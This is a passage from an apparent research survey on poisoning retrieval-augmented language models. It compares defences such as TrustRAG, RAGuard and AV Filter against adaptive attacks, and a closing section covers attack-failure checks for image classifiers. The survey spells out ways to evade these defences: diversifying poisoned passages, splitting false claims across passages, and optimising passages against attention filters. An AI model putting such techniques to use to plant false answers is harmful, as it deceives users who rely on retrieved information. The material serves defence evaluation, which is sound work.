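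The similarity rule can't work as the paper describes it. About 67,000 of NQ's 2.7 million passages are in the top 2.5% for similarity to any given question. The 15 that the retriever fetches are the most similar of all, so the rule would remove nearly all of them, clean or poisoned. Since RAGuard removed few clean passages in the tests, its code presumably sets the cut-off in some other way. An attacker who planned around the published rule would then be adapting to the wrong rule, which is another reason to read the code first.

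The paper reports that RAGuard withstood two adaptive attacks, based on machine and human paraphrase. Paraphrasing can make a passage smoother, but it only rewords an old attack. To test the decision rule itself, an attacker would score every draft on all three measures and keep revising the ones that fail. This would need little computation, because RAGuard measures perplexity with GPT-2, a small public model.

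Such an attack would also undermine the paper's theoretical argument, which bounds a poisoned passage's chance of survival by multiplying the three filters' miss rates. If each filter misses 20% of poisoned passages, the product is 0.8%. But multiplying is valid only if the filters miss passages independently. If all three miss the same passages, 20% survive. An adaptive attacker writes passages to evade all three.

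RAGPart and RAGMask look for traces of poison in the retriever. RAGMask hides words in a passage and checks whether its similarity to the question changes sharply, as it would if the passage ranked highly because of a few planted words. RAGPart splits documents into fragments before combining their vectors, which reduces the effect of words planted in one place. An adaptive test of either defence should spread the wording that matches the question throughout the passage, though this may lower the passage's rank or leave less room for the false claim.

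An attacker can sometimes remove such a trace easily. Choudhary and colleagues also tested a cruder filter, which uses a separate model to rank the retrieved passages by relevance and drops the top one, since poisoned passages answer the question unusually directly. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 23.4% to 5.0% with Mistral-7B as the answering model, but an attacker who knows the rule only needs a poisoned passage to rank second.

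### Resemblance between poisoned passages

In the RAGuard paper's test on NQ, TrustRAG's filtering of similar passages missed only 5.9% of PoisonedRAG's passages but also removed 55.2% of the clean ones, and the system answered 56.2% of the questions correctly. The RAGuard paper proposes a rival defence, but its figures suggest that part of TrustRAG's low ASR comes from removing most passages, whether poisoned or clean. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to prevent correct answers.

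The attacker has two obvious ways to avoid forming a cluster. They can give each passage a different style and line of argument, as Chen and colleagues do in *Divide and Doubt*, or insert only one passage. Varied passages are less persuasive overall if some lines of argument are weaker than others, and a single passage has to outweigh all the clean ones.

How much an attack weakens when it uses only one poisoned passage depends on the clean passages retrieved with it. Choudhary and colleagues placed one PoisonedRAG passage among ten retrieved passages, with no defence, and tested three models on NQ questions. The attack succeeded 5–9% of the time when the clean passages came from Google Search and 35–50% of the time when they came from Wikipedia. A tester who tried this adaptation only with Google Search might conclude that TrustRAG leaves attackers little chance of success.

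### Being outnumbered

RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and extracts keywords from the answers. It keeps only keywords that appear in more answers than the assumed number of poisoned passages could produce, then uses them to write the final answer. If the defender assumes one poisoned passage, RobustRAG drops a false answer that appears only once. An attacker would naturally adapt by inserting more passages that support the same false answer, which is the opposite of what works against TrustRAG. A system that used both defences would be harder to attack than one that used either alone.

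Poisoned passages can outvote the clean ones without being a majority, because many clean passages don't help answer the question. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that only 26% of the passages retrieved for RealtimeQA contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for NQ and 19% for the TriviaQA question set. At those rates, two or three passages in ten typically state the answer, so three poisoned passages could match or outnumber them.

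The choice of questions can have the same effect without any extra poison. On HotpotQA, a model that sees one clean passage at a time often lacks some of the facts it needs and replies that it doesn't know. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests with Wikipedia, one PoisonedRAG passage among ten beat RobustRAG's keyword version on 16–25% of HotpotQA questions and 5–10% of NQ questions. An adaptive test should therefore include questions that few clean passages answer, unless the developer's claim excludes them.

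Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each passage separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the defence keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. For example, if seven passages date an event to 1998 and three date it to 2001, the defence keeps the seven.

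With 50 passages, checking every set would take too long, so the defence draws 20 samples of two passages each, favouring high-ranked passages. It has the model answer from each sample, then looks for the largest consistent set of samples.

Shen and colleagues built an adaptive attack on the contradiction check. They plant an instruction for the model to name both the correct and the false answer as alternatives. In the example above, "1998 or 2001" does not contradict "1998", so the poisoned passage can join the majority. They tested this attack and their ordinary one on RealtimeQA, using Mistral-7B and 50 retrieved passages, and compared the averages over five runs.

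| Rank of the poisoned passage | Selected: ordinary | Selected: adapted | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 72.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| 25 | 12.3% | 12.6% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 71.8% | 71.2% |

At rank 1, the adapted passage survived more often, but accuracy did not fall. At rank 50, the contradiction check hardly matters because, with Shen and colleagues' weights, a passage there enters at least one of the 20 samples for only about 2% of questions, compared with about 99% at rank 1.

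They explain that the adapted passage does less harm once it survives, because the model sees two alternatives and tends to choose the one that other passages support. In terms of the chain, the attack gained at S but lost at G. This explanation is plausible, and without the defence the adapted attack was much weaker at rank 50, where accuracy was 33.4% compared with 9.2% under the ordinary attack. But the evidence is weakest at rank 1, the only place where the adaptation improved survival, because accuracy there without the defence was almost the same under both attacks (39.0% and 38.8%).

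This test targeted the defence's decision rule, which makes it better than rewording an old attack. However, it used a single handwritten idea on 100 questions and one model, without searching for a better one. The idea also changed the attacker's goal. The model only had to offer the false answer as one of two options, which is a poor result for an attacker who wanted the model to assert it. A stronger attack would search for passages that avoid contradiction when the model reads them alone but still push the final answer towards the target. Shen and colleagues also call for a wider range of adaptive attacks.

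The attacker may gain more by varying rank. Under Shen and colleagues' ordinary attack, the ASR on RealtimeQA rose from about 1% at rank 50 to about 22% at rank 1. They argue that decades of work on search engines have made the top ranks hard to manipulate. That is a fair point about web search, but it is much less reassuring for a closed collection with an ordinary retriever, where PoisonedRAG's passages reach the top five nearly every time.

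### Concentrated influence on the answer

When a language model writes an answer, it gives each word of its input a weight, called attention. Choudhary and colleagues' AV Filter adds up the attention that each passage receives and converts the totals into percentage shares. A poisoned passage that has to override nine clean ones will probably draw an unusually large share. The filter computes the variance of the shares and, if it exceeds 26.2, removes the passage with the largest share. It repeats this until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the attacker is assumed to have inserted, which in the main tests is one in ten.

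An attacker can use this rule to calculate how inconspicuous a passage has to be. With ten passages, the average share is 10%. If the poisoned passage has share s and the other nine are equal, the variance is (s − 10)²/9, which stays below 26.2 until s reaches about 25%. The poisoned passage can therefore draw two and a half times the average share without triggering the filter.

To build their adaptive attack, Choudhary and colleagues started from PoisonedRAG passages and minimised

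L₁ + λ·L₂,

where L₁ is low when the model gives the target answer and L₂ is the variance that the filter measures. They searched with two existing methods for attacking language models. GCG swaps words using gradients, while AutoDAN evolves candidate texts over many rounds. They set λ to 0.1 after trying three values on one question set.

The table compares the results with those for ordinary PoisonedRAG. The clean passages came from Google Search, and the filter counted attention to every word in a passage.

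| Model and questions | PoisonedRAG, no defence | PoisonedRAG, AV Filter | GCG, AV Filter | AutoDAN, AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA (multiple choice) | 27.6% | 12.6% | 15% | 35% |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA | 17.2% | 6.6% | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 2, NQ | 5.8% | 3.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA (multiple choice) | 30.0% | 8.4% | 25% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 23.4% | 8.6% | 25% | 15% |
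| Mistral-7B, NQ | 9.2% | 4.0% | 35% | 25% |

This is the only developers' test described here that searched for passages using the quantity in the defence's decision rule. The average ASR against the filter rose from about 7% with PoisonedRAG to 22% with the adaptive attack. Some of the rise may come from the choice of questions, because the PoisonedRAG figures cover 100 questions per set while the adaptive ones cover only 20, and Choudhary and colleagues gave priority to questions on which existing attacks had succeeded.

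The same problem affects their claim that adaptive attacks on the filter still succeed less often than attacks on an undefended system. In five of the six rows, the better adaptive attack has a higher ASR than PoisonedRAG with no defence. The claim may well hold for the 20 chosen questions, but the published figures cannot be compared fairly. The sample is also small. An ASR of 35% means 7 successes out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59%.

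More concerning, some attacks that weren't designed for this filter did better than the adaptive ones. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, CorruptRAG, the single-passage attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, succeeded 38.8% of the time against the same version of the filter, while the adaptive attacks reached at most 30%. When the clean passages came from Wikipedia, a simple planted instruction succeeded on 45.6% of NQ questions. The headline figure of "up to 35%" is therefore lower than success rates Choudhary and colleagues had already measured. An attacker could start the search from CorruptRAG's passages instead of PoisonedRAG's.

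When the filter counted attention only to the five most-attended words in each passage, that 45.6% fell to 6.4%. This version may be much better, but the adaptive attacks targeted only the version that counts every word.

The search itself also leaves room for improvement:

- The filter reorders the passages by attention before measuring the variance, while the attack, as published, measures it in the original order. The attack therefore minimises a slightly different quantity from the one that the filter checks.
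- The search stops as soon as the variance falls below the cut-off, although further steps might make the target answer more likely.
- The search runs for only 100 steps.
- Results for GCG and AutoDAN appear separately. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA they succeeded on 30% and 20% of questions, so an attacker who tried both would succeed on between 30% and 50%.

Choudhary and colleagues placed the poisoned passage directly into the retrieved set, and their loss doesn't reward a high rank, so the optimised passages might rank lower than the originals. To test the whole chain, including retrieval, the loss would need a third term for similarity to the question. The attack would probably then be less successful at the later steps, because it would have to meet all three aims at once.

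### Tracing poison after a complaint

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a defence that runs only after a user reports a wrong answer. It retrieves the top passages for the user's question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce the reported answer. It removes the passages the model flags, then retrieves replacements and checks them the same way until it has as many apparently clean passages as the system normally retrieves.

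An attacker can't easily hide this sign, because a passage that gives the target answer by itself has to support that answer somehow. The defence can also use the false answer, which isn't available to a filter that runs before the system answers. But the defence only works after at least one user has received the wrong answer and reported it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested RAGForensics against two adaptive attacks, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of it. The first adds a sentence claiming that the passage leads to the correct answer. The second inserts the correct answer to make the passage look harmless. They applied each to three existing attacks on three question sets. RAGForensics classified 96.4–100% of passages correctly and missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned ones.

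Both adaptations target the judging model, but only by adding fixed wording to old passages. Nobody used the judge's verdicts to revise the passages. Nasr and colleagues' searches revised attacks using this kind of feedback and got past filters for prompt injection in most cases. Testing these two adaptations therefore gives little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who can run their own copy of the judge, which by default is the commercially available GPT-4o-mini.

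Even the low miss rate, 4.7% of poisoned passages, could leave a poisoned passage in place for up to 23% of questions, because each question has five and the attacker needs only one to get past the defence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not report how often the false answer persisted after these adaptive attacks, so P(G | R, S) is unknown.

Both adaptations also leave each passage openly supporting the false answer, which is what RAGForensics looks for. A harder test would split the false claim across passages, so that each looks harmless alone and the model reaches the target answer only by combining them. RAGForensics judges passages one at a time and might miss all of them. However, the attack would fail whenever the retriever missed one of the passages.

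## Retrieval defences retested with attacks built against them

Most developers of retrieval defences have tested only their own defence against adapted attacks. Since 2025, other researchers have run many attacks against many defences in the same system. The first large comparison used existing attacks. In later ones, researchers changed the poisoned passages to get past particular kinds of defence.

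### A benchmark of existing attacks

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests seven defences against 13 attacks. Seven of the attacks plant a false answer, and the other six are meant to make the system refuse to answer. Each test uses 100 questions, K = 5 and GPT-4o-mini, which answers the questions and judges whether an attack succeeded. The table shows the ASR of four attacks on NQ.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG | Forced refusal |
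|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 93% | 83% | 88% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% | 7% |
| Astute RAG | 58% | 42% | 69% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% |

Rewording the question made almost no difference, and neither did the two simple filters. The vector-length filter removes passages whose vectors are unusually long. This benchmark ranks passages by cosine similarity, which does not depend on vector length, so long vectors would not have helped the attacks.

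InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved passages support its answer, and Astute RAG has it combine them with its own knowledge. Both nearly stopped the refusal attack but did little against the false answers that PoisonedRAG induces. RobustRAG was better against false answers but still let the refusal attack succeed more than half the time. How the three defences rank therefore depends on the kind of attack.

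TrustRAG was clearly the best defence, and kept the success rates of all seven false-answer attacks to 3–6% on NQ and 6–9% on HotpotQA. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found it more effective than InstructRAG and RobustRAG. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites the benchmark as evidence that "hybrid" defences, which combine filtering with changes to how the model answers, beat defences with a single mechanism. But TrustRAG was the only hybrid in the benchmark, so its result may be weak evidence about other hybrids.

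TrustRAG kept ASR low but greatly reduced accuracy. According to its logs, the first stage often removed all five retrieved passages, even when all were harmless. Phantom, a refusal attack, failed to get its passages into the top five, so the system was working with clean passages in those tests. TrustRAG still cut the system's accuracy from 99% to 82% on NQ and from 97% to 59% on HotpotQA. Under the false-answer attacks on HotpotQA, accuracy with TrustRAG was 56–61%, about the same as with clean passages. The two tests used different questions, but the similar accuracy suggests that the model was mostly answering from memory in both.

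Adding correct passages to the collection, which nearly stopped PoisonedRAG, also worked better against CorruptRAG than most of the other defences. Adding 30 passages per question cut CorruptRAG's ASR on NQ from 88% to 20%. However, Zhang and colleagues began each added passage with the exact target question, and an operator would rarely know which questions an attacker will target.

Zhang and colleagues did not adapt any of the 13 attacks to a defence, so TrustRAG's 3–6% is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

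### Divide and Doubt

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published an attack designed to defeat defences that compare retrieved passages. Four of its five passages support the false answer, in different styles and for different reasons. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer. A second language model checks that each passage supports the false answer on its own, and a program sends passages back for revision if their wording overlaps too much.

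They tested eight defences with three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and NQ, with B = K = 5. Replies that also contained the correct answer did not count as successful attacks. For comparison, they ran PoisonedRAG on the same questions and false answers, and had the same model write the passages for both attacks.

SeCon-RAG filters clusters of similar passages, as TrustRAG does, and checks the rest for conflicts. RAGDefender also groups similar passages and removes those that look suspicious. The table gives the ASR on HotpotQA, averaged over the three models. DND stands for Divide and Doubt.

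| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | DND, black-box | PoisonedRAG, white-box | DND, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| TrustRAG | 2.3% | 29.0% | 2.3% | 36.3% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.3% | 26.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| RAGuard | 5.7% | 63.7% | 8.3% | 68.3% |
| Astute RAG | 48.0% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 54.0% |
| RobustRAG | 68.3% | 69.7% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| InstructRAG | 79.0% | 81.3% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
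| RAGDefender | 92.0% | 91.0% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 92.7% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

Against a black-box attacker, RAGuard looks about eight times as good as Astute RAG when PoisonedRAG is the only test, but the two are level when tested with DND.

RAGuard's developers had tested it against paraphrased attacks, which did not reveal this weakness. Chen and colleagues also ran Adversarial Decoding, an older attack that generates readable text to meet an attacker's objective. It exposed much of the weakness, beating RAGuard on 48% of HotpotQA questions on average. DND did about 15 percentage points better than Adversarial Decoding, the best older attack, and 58 points better than black-box PoisonedRAG. Against TrustRAG, however, none of the older attacks averaged more than 8%, so DND's new design made a real difference.

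Results for four defences hardly changed because PoisonedRAG already beat them most of the time. The test setup partly explains this. With B = K = 5, the attacker can fill every retrieved slot, and in a separate run with the same retriever, about 98% of DND's HotpotQA passages reached the top five. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG rely on clean passages outnumbering poisoned ones. Their high ASRs show that they fail when this condition is not met, but do not refute the developers' claims about cases where it holds.

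When all five passages are poisoned, the model can answer correctly only from its own knowledge. TrustRAG's second stage uses that knowledge, so TrustRAG has an advantage in this test that is unrelated to how well it separates poisoned passages from clean ones.

The results on NQ vary more. Against TrustRAG, the average ASR rose from 4.0% to 18.3% with black-box access and from 3.3% to 26.7% with white-box access. Against RAGuard, it rose from 58.3% to 81.0% with black-box access and from 23.3% to 85.0% with white-box access. Even black-box PoisonedRAG, an unmodified attack from 2024, succeeded against RAGuard on more than half of the NQ questions. The RAGuard paper had concentrated on white-box attackers, and RAGuard does much better against their unmodified attacks.

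Across the 27 black-box comparisons on NQ (three models, each tested with no defence and with each of eight defences), DND had a higher ASR than PoisonedRAG in 18 and a lower one in nine. Against RobustRAG, its ASR was lower with all three models, averaging 44.7% compared with PoisonedRAG's 49.7%. Each comparison covers only 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the rises against TrustRAG and RAGuard are too large to be explained that way.

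### Why the undefended system cannot show which attack is stronger

Chen and colleagues' attack limits how much wording its passages share, both in the most similar pair and on average over all pairs. They also built versions without one or both limits. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over both question sets and both kinds of access. The "defended" column averages results under TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG.

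| Limits kept | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | Poisoned passages that survive the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 93.0% | 43.6% | 90.5% |
| Most similar pair only | 93.0% | 43.8% | 90.3% |
| Average only | 93.2% | 40.9% | 81.0% |
| Neither | 94.8% | 26.5% | 42.9% |

The version with neither limit looks slightly better than the others on the undefended system but is clearly the worst against the defences. A tester who chose the version with the highest ASR on the undefended system would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

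The overlap limits explain only part of the attack's advantage. In the main tests, PoisonedRAG's ASR averaged about 3% against the same two defences with the same model, compared with 26.5% for DND with neither limit. The rest of the advantage presumably comes from the varied styles and arguments and from the passage that casts doubt. Replacing that passage with another supporting passage lowered the ASR by about seven points, averaged over all the defences and the undefended system.

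The similarity of an attack's passages can also be a poor guide to whether the attack will get past a defence. Chen and colleagues used the retriever's vectors to compare the passages written for each HotpotQA question. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, black-box DND averaged 0.71 and white-box PoisonedRAG 0.70. Yet against TrustRAG, DND succeeded 29.0% of the time and PoisonedRAG only 2.3%. TrustRAG's filter uses a different model's vectors and also compares wording, so passages that differ by the retriever's measure may still be similar by the filter's. An attacker should measure similarity the way the defence does.

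With both limits in place, the ablation gives an ASR of 43.6%, but the corresponding figures in the main results average only 33%. This difference is unexplained. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the passages for the ablation, so a fresh set of passages may change the result by around ten points. Removing both limits has a larger effect, 17 points, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

### What an attacker with feedback might add

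DND used no feedback from the defences. An attacker who could run a copy of TrustRAG might write several sets of passages for each question and keep one that worked. The ten-point difference between the two builds suggests that this could help.

Such an attacker should probably concentrate on TrustRAG's second stage, in which the model weighs the remaining passages against its own knowledge. With both overlap limits, about nine in ten poisoned passages survived the filter, but fewer than half of the attacks succeeded. TrustRAG's developers tested an existing attack on NQ, and it succeeded 52% of the time against the filter alone and 4% against both stages (*TrustRAG*, 2025). DND's passage that casts doubt may help against the second stage, but Chen and colleagues never used the model's replies to improve that passage.

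For now, TrustRAG still blocks most attempts. The highest ASR against it in these tests was 42%, for white-box DND with Qwen on HotpotQA. SeCon-RAG's similar results add little independent evidence, because Chen and colleagues used the same first filter for both defences.

They followed the defences' official implementations and reported settings, but they had RAGuard retrieve five passages, whereas its developers retrieve 15. With only five poisoned passages per question, at least ten of those 15 would be clean. The ASR of 64–68% on HotpotQA may therefore overstate how vulnerable RAGuard is in its published set-up.

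The retriever also affects the result. In a separate run over both question sets, black-box DND averaged 23.7% against TrustRAG with the usual retriever and 13.0% with another, DPR. About 86% of the poisoned passages reached the top five with the usual retriever, compared with 43% with DPR. TrustRAG was the same in both cases, so much of the improvement probably came from DPR fetching fewer poisoned passages.

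### Retests that remove one clue at a time

DND changes several features of the passages at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a defence relied on. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, changed one feature at a time. They deleted the target question, which a filter can recognise, from the start of PoisonedRAG's released NQ passages and left the rest unchanged. On a set of medical questions, they padded the poisoned passages, which were much shorter than the clean ones, to a normal length.

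The table shows the share of poisoned passages that each filter missed. It covers only TrustRAG's first stage.

| Questions | Change to the passages | RAGuard | TrustRAG, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | None | 19.1% | 0.0% |
| NQ | Target question deleted | 76.3% | 7.0% |
| Medical | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Medical | Padded with ordinary sentences | 51.9% | 78.1% |
| Medical | Padded with the same sentences, words shuffled | 0.0% | 82.7% |

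Deleting the question defeats RAGuard but not TrustRAG, because the five passages still resemble one another. Padding defeats TrustRAG's first stage, probably because the added text makes the passages less alike. The shuffled version separates the effect of length from the effect of fluent text. It fails completely against RAGuard, which measures perplexity and easily detects garbled words. If only one of these changes had been tested, the conclusion about which filter was stronger could have depended on which change it was.

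None of these changes requires gradients or access to the defence, but they can make the poisoned passages harder to retrieve. In Kumar and Sahaym's small collection of about 24,000 passages, the retriever still fetched 93% of the poisoned NQ passages after they deleted the question from them. With the released passages and the clean top five from the full collection, however, the average number of poisoned passages in the top five fell from 4.8 to 2.4.

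The tests also measured only which passages got past the defences, not what the model answered. A passage padded with shuffled words might pass the filter but fail to change the model's answer. Each result is based on just 40 questions, and the researchers tested their own versions of most of the defences. An earlier draft seriously misrepresented DRS because they had set it up incorrectly. They did run the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender on the NQ passages, and TrustRAG's results were close to those from the researchers' version.

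The released code also helps explain TrustRAG's low ASR against PoisonedRAG. When the passages contained the target question, all five retrieved passages were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned an empty context for 84. Removing every passage is right when all of them are poisoned, but in the benchmark's logs TrustRAG also removes them all when they are harmless.

Kumar and Sahaym then examined 21 published evaluations of retrieval defences. They confirmed that eight had used poisoned passages containing the target question, while only three reported a test without the question. The ratings for adaptive testing in *Protection Is Not One Event* are more encouraging, but that survey describes white-box PoisonedRAG as adaptive, although the attack adapts only to the retriever. Some of the tests it rates well may therefore have used attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

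### Changing the number of passages, or splitting the claim

An attacker can also adapt by changing the number of poisoned passages. *Prevented is Not Protected* tested TrustRAG on HotpotQA with ordinary PoisonedRAG passages and counted replies that mentioned the false answer. With five poisoned passages, TrustRAG reduced the count from 96 in 100 to 32. With one, the count was 60 with or without TrustRAG. By contrast, a detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 such replies with one poisoned passage and none with five.

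These counts come from matching text, so they include replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. When a language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, TrustRAG did reduce the one-passage attack's successes, from 35 to 11. Chen and colleagues also matched text, so their figures for TrustRAG may be somewhat too high as well, although they excluded replies containing the correct answer.

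*InceptionRAG* splits the false claim between two passages, an approach that could also be tried against RAGForensics. On the NQ dataset, its attack succeeded 72.3% of the time against an attention-based defence like AV Filter, while older attacks succeeded at most 16.7% of the time. AV Filter's developers had reached at most 35% with their own adaptive attacks, which kept the whole claim in one passage. The two tests used different set-ups, but they suggest that the developers tried too narrow a range of attacks.

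## Checking whether a failed attack shows a strong defence or a weak attack

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. A tester can check for a weak attack by running it where a working attack is certain to succeed. If it fails there, it has a fault, and its failure against the defence proves little. Passing this check doesn't prove that the attack is strong, because it may still miss adversarial examples elsewhere.

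### Checks for attacks on image classifiers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists many such checks. The simplest is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat, so a working attack must succeed every time.

A similar argument works at a limit of ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, so with ten equally common labels it is right for at most 10% of images. Yet one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at this limit. It used error-correcting codes to combine several networks. Its developers cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that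 the gradients were masked, because no real defence could keep 40%, and found the numerically unstable code that had spoiled them.

A claimed accuracy can also be implausible because the attacker is allowed to change an image enough that people would read it differently. The defence that compresses images with a Fourier-type transform had a reported accuracy of over 75% on handwritten digits when the attacker could change 55 pixels, even though changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit.

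The ASR should rise as ε grows, and must not fall, because a larger limit still allows every smaller change. Doubling the number of steps should eventually stop raising the ASR. With ε = 8/255, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. Restarting from about ten random points shows whether the result depends on where the search began. However, an attack with the wrong loss, like AutoAttack against the dummy-label defence, can also level off, so levelling off doesn't prove that the attack is strong.

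White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because an attacker with full access can ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack. If the black-box attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading, as they were for k-Winners-Take-All. Testers should compare the attacks image by image. A failed black-box attack is weaker evidence of robustness, especially if the defence is randomised, because randomness also disrupts black-box attacks.

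Random search should be the weakest attack, because it doesn't use information from the classifier to choose its changes. If it finds adversarial examples that the main attack missed, the main attack can be improved. The paper suggests trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images.

If a defence relies on randomness, the attack should succeed once the tester fixes the random choices. The attack should also succeed on a similar model without the defence. A newly invented attack should succeed on models known to be weak.

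*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that some useless defences would pass every item on its list, and that some of the strongest known defences do not meet them all. A paper can also avoid obvious warning signs by reporting very little. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in *The Odds are Odd*, partly because it gave few results beyond its detection rates.

### A classifier that made mistakes by chance

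The generative classifier among the thirteen defences draws ten random internal descriptions of the image for each possible label, tries to reconstruct the image and the label from them, and turns the results into a score. Its developers' attacks failed to bring accuracy to 0% even with ε = 0.5 on handwritten digits and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks were inadequate. The digit result is stronger evidence because ε = 0.5 guarantees that a successful attack exists, while 25/255, though three times the usual limit, does not.

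Taking more steps and drawing more random descriptions did not help. Tramèr and colleagues then tried random changes with many restarts, and after a few thousand attempts accuracy on the digits fell below 50%. This would normally suggest only that the gradient attack was faulty, but when they submitted the same unaltered image repeatedly, the classifier got it wrong 5–10% of the time.

An attacker could therefore succeed by resubmitting an image without changing it. If an image has a 5% chance of being misclassified each time, the chance of at least one error in 50 attempts is about 92%. Drawing more descriptions per image would reduce these errors but make the classifier slower. A tester who counts an attack as successful if any of its attempts works should make the same number of attempts with unaltered images, to see how many successes come from chance.

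Tramèr and colleagues then built more reliable adversarial examples. On the digits, each one fooled the classifier and its detector about 90% of the time. To find out why the examples failed the other 10% of the time, the researchers fixed the random seed, which did not affect accuracy on ordinary images. A simple gradient attack then succeeded every time, so the remaining failures came from the classifier's randomness.

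### Six signs of a failing attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned several checks into software that monitors a gradient attack for six signs of failure.

| Sign | How the software detects it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or causes an error | Use a differentiable stand-in (BPDA) |
| Unstable output | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random draws (EOT) |
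| Discarded success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the image freely | Change the loss |

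The standard PGD attack in four popular libraries could discard a successful image, because it returned the last image it reached even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. In the original test of a defence that randomly transforms images, the attack discarded a success for about a third of the images.

Pintor and colleagues applied the software to seven defences, most of which earlier researchers had already broken. The original attacks left robust accuracy at 32–95%. Fixing the faults that the software detected in those attacks reduced it to 0–9%. The 9% was for k-Winners-Take-All, where two of the signs remained, indicating that a better attack was possible. Tramèr and colleagues had already found one, which brought accuracy close to zero.

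The software raised no warning when a sound attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, or when a sound attack left an adversarially trained classifier with 48% accuracy. It therefore seems to respond to faults in the attack and not just to high accuracy. But each result covers only 100 images, and Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because earlier tests of them were known to be wrong.

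Pintor and colleagues then examined six newer defences whose accuracy under attack was 47–90%. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attacks failed on two to ten of the ten images tried for each defence. The researchers call all six evaluations unreliable. The attacks were clearly faulty, but measuring how much they overstated accuracy within the usual limit would require a stronger attack.

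### Planting adversarial examples

Even if none of the six signs appears, the attack may have missed adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, therefore build a version of the defended classifier that certainly has one. They keep the whole network except its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. For each test image, they usually proceed as follows:

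1. Draw 999 random images within ε of the original, and one more at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel has changed by the full ε.
2. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original and the 999 images, and another label to the corner image. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
3. Run the developers' attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

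The corner image is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has failed even though one exists. Finding any other image with the second label also counts as success. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of test images. They also run a random search for comparison, since a test that random search passes is too easy to show much about an attack's strength.

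A defence with a detector needs two tests. In the first, the planted image goes undetected, and the attack must find an undetected adversarial example. But the detector may hardly react on the new classifier, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. The second test therefore requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector flags. An attack that passes only one test probably isn't taking the detector into account.

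Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attacks on thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The other two had not been broken before:

- For a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of test images. Some layers had kept updating their statistics during the attack, which changed how the classifier behaved. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time. Robust accuracy on the real defence fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
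- For a detector called ML-LOO, the original attack scored 26% on the first test and 63% on the second, because it ignored the detector. A new attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary image scored 99%. It reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

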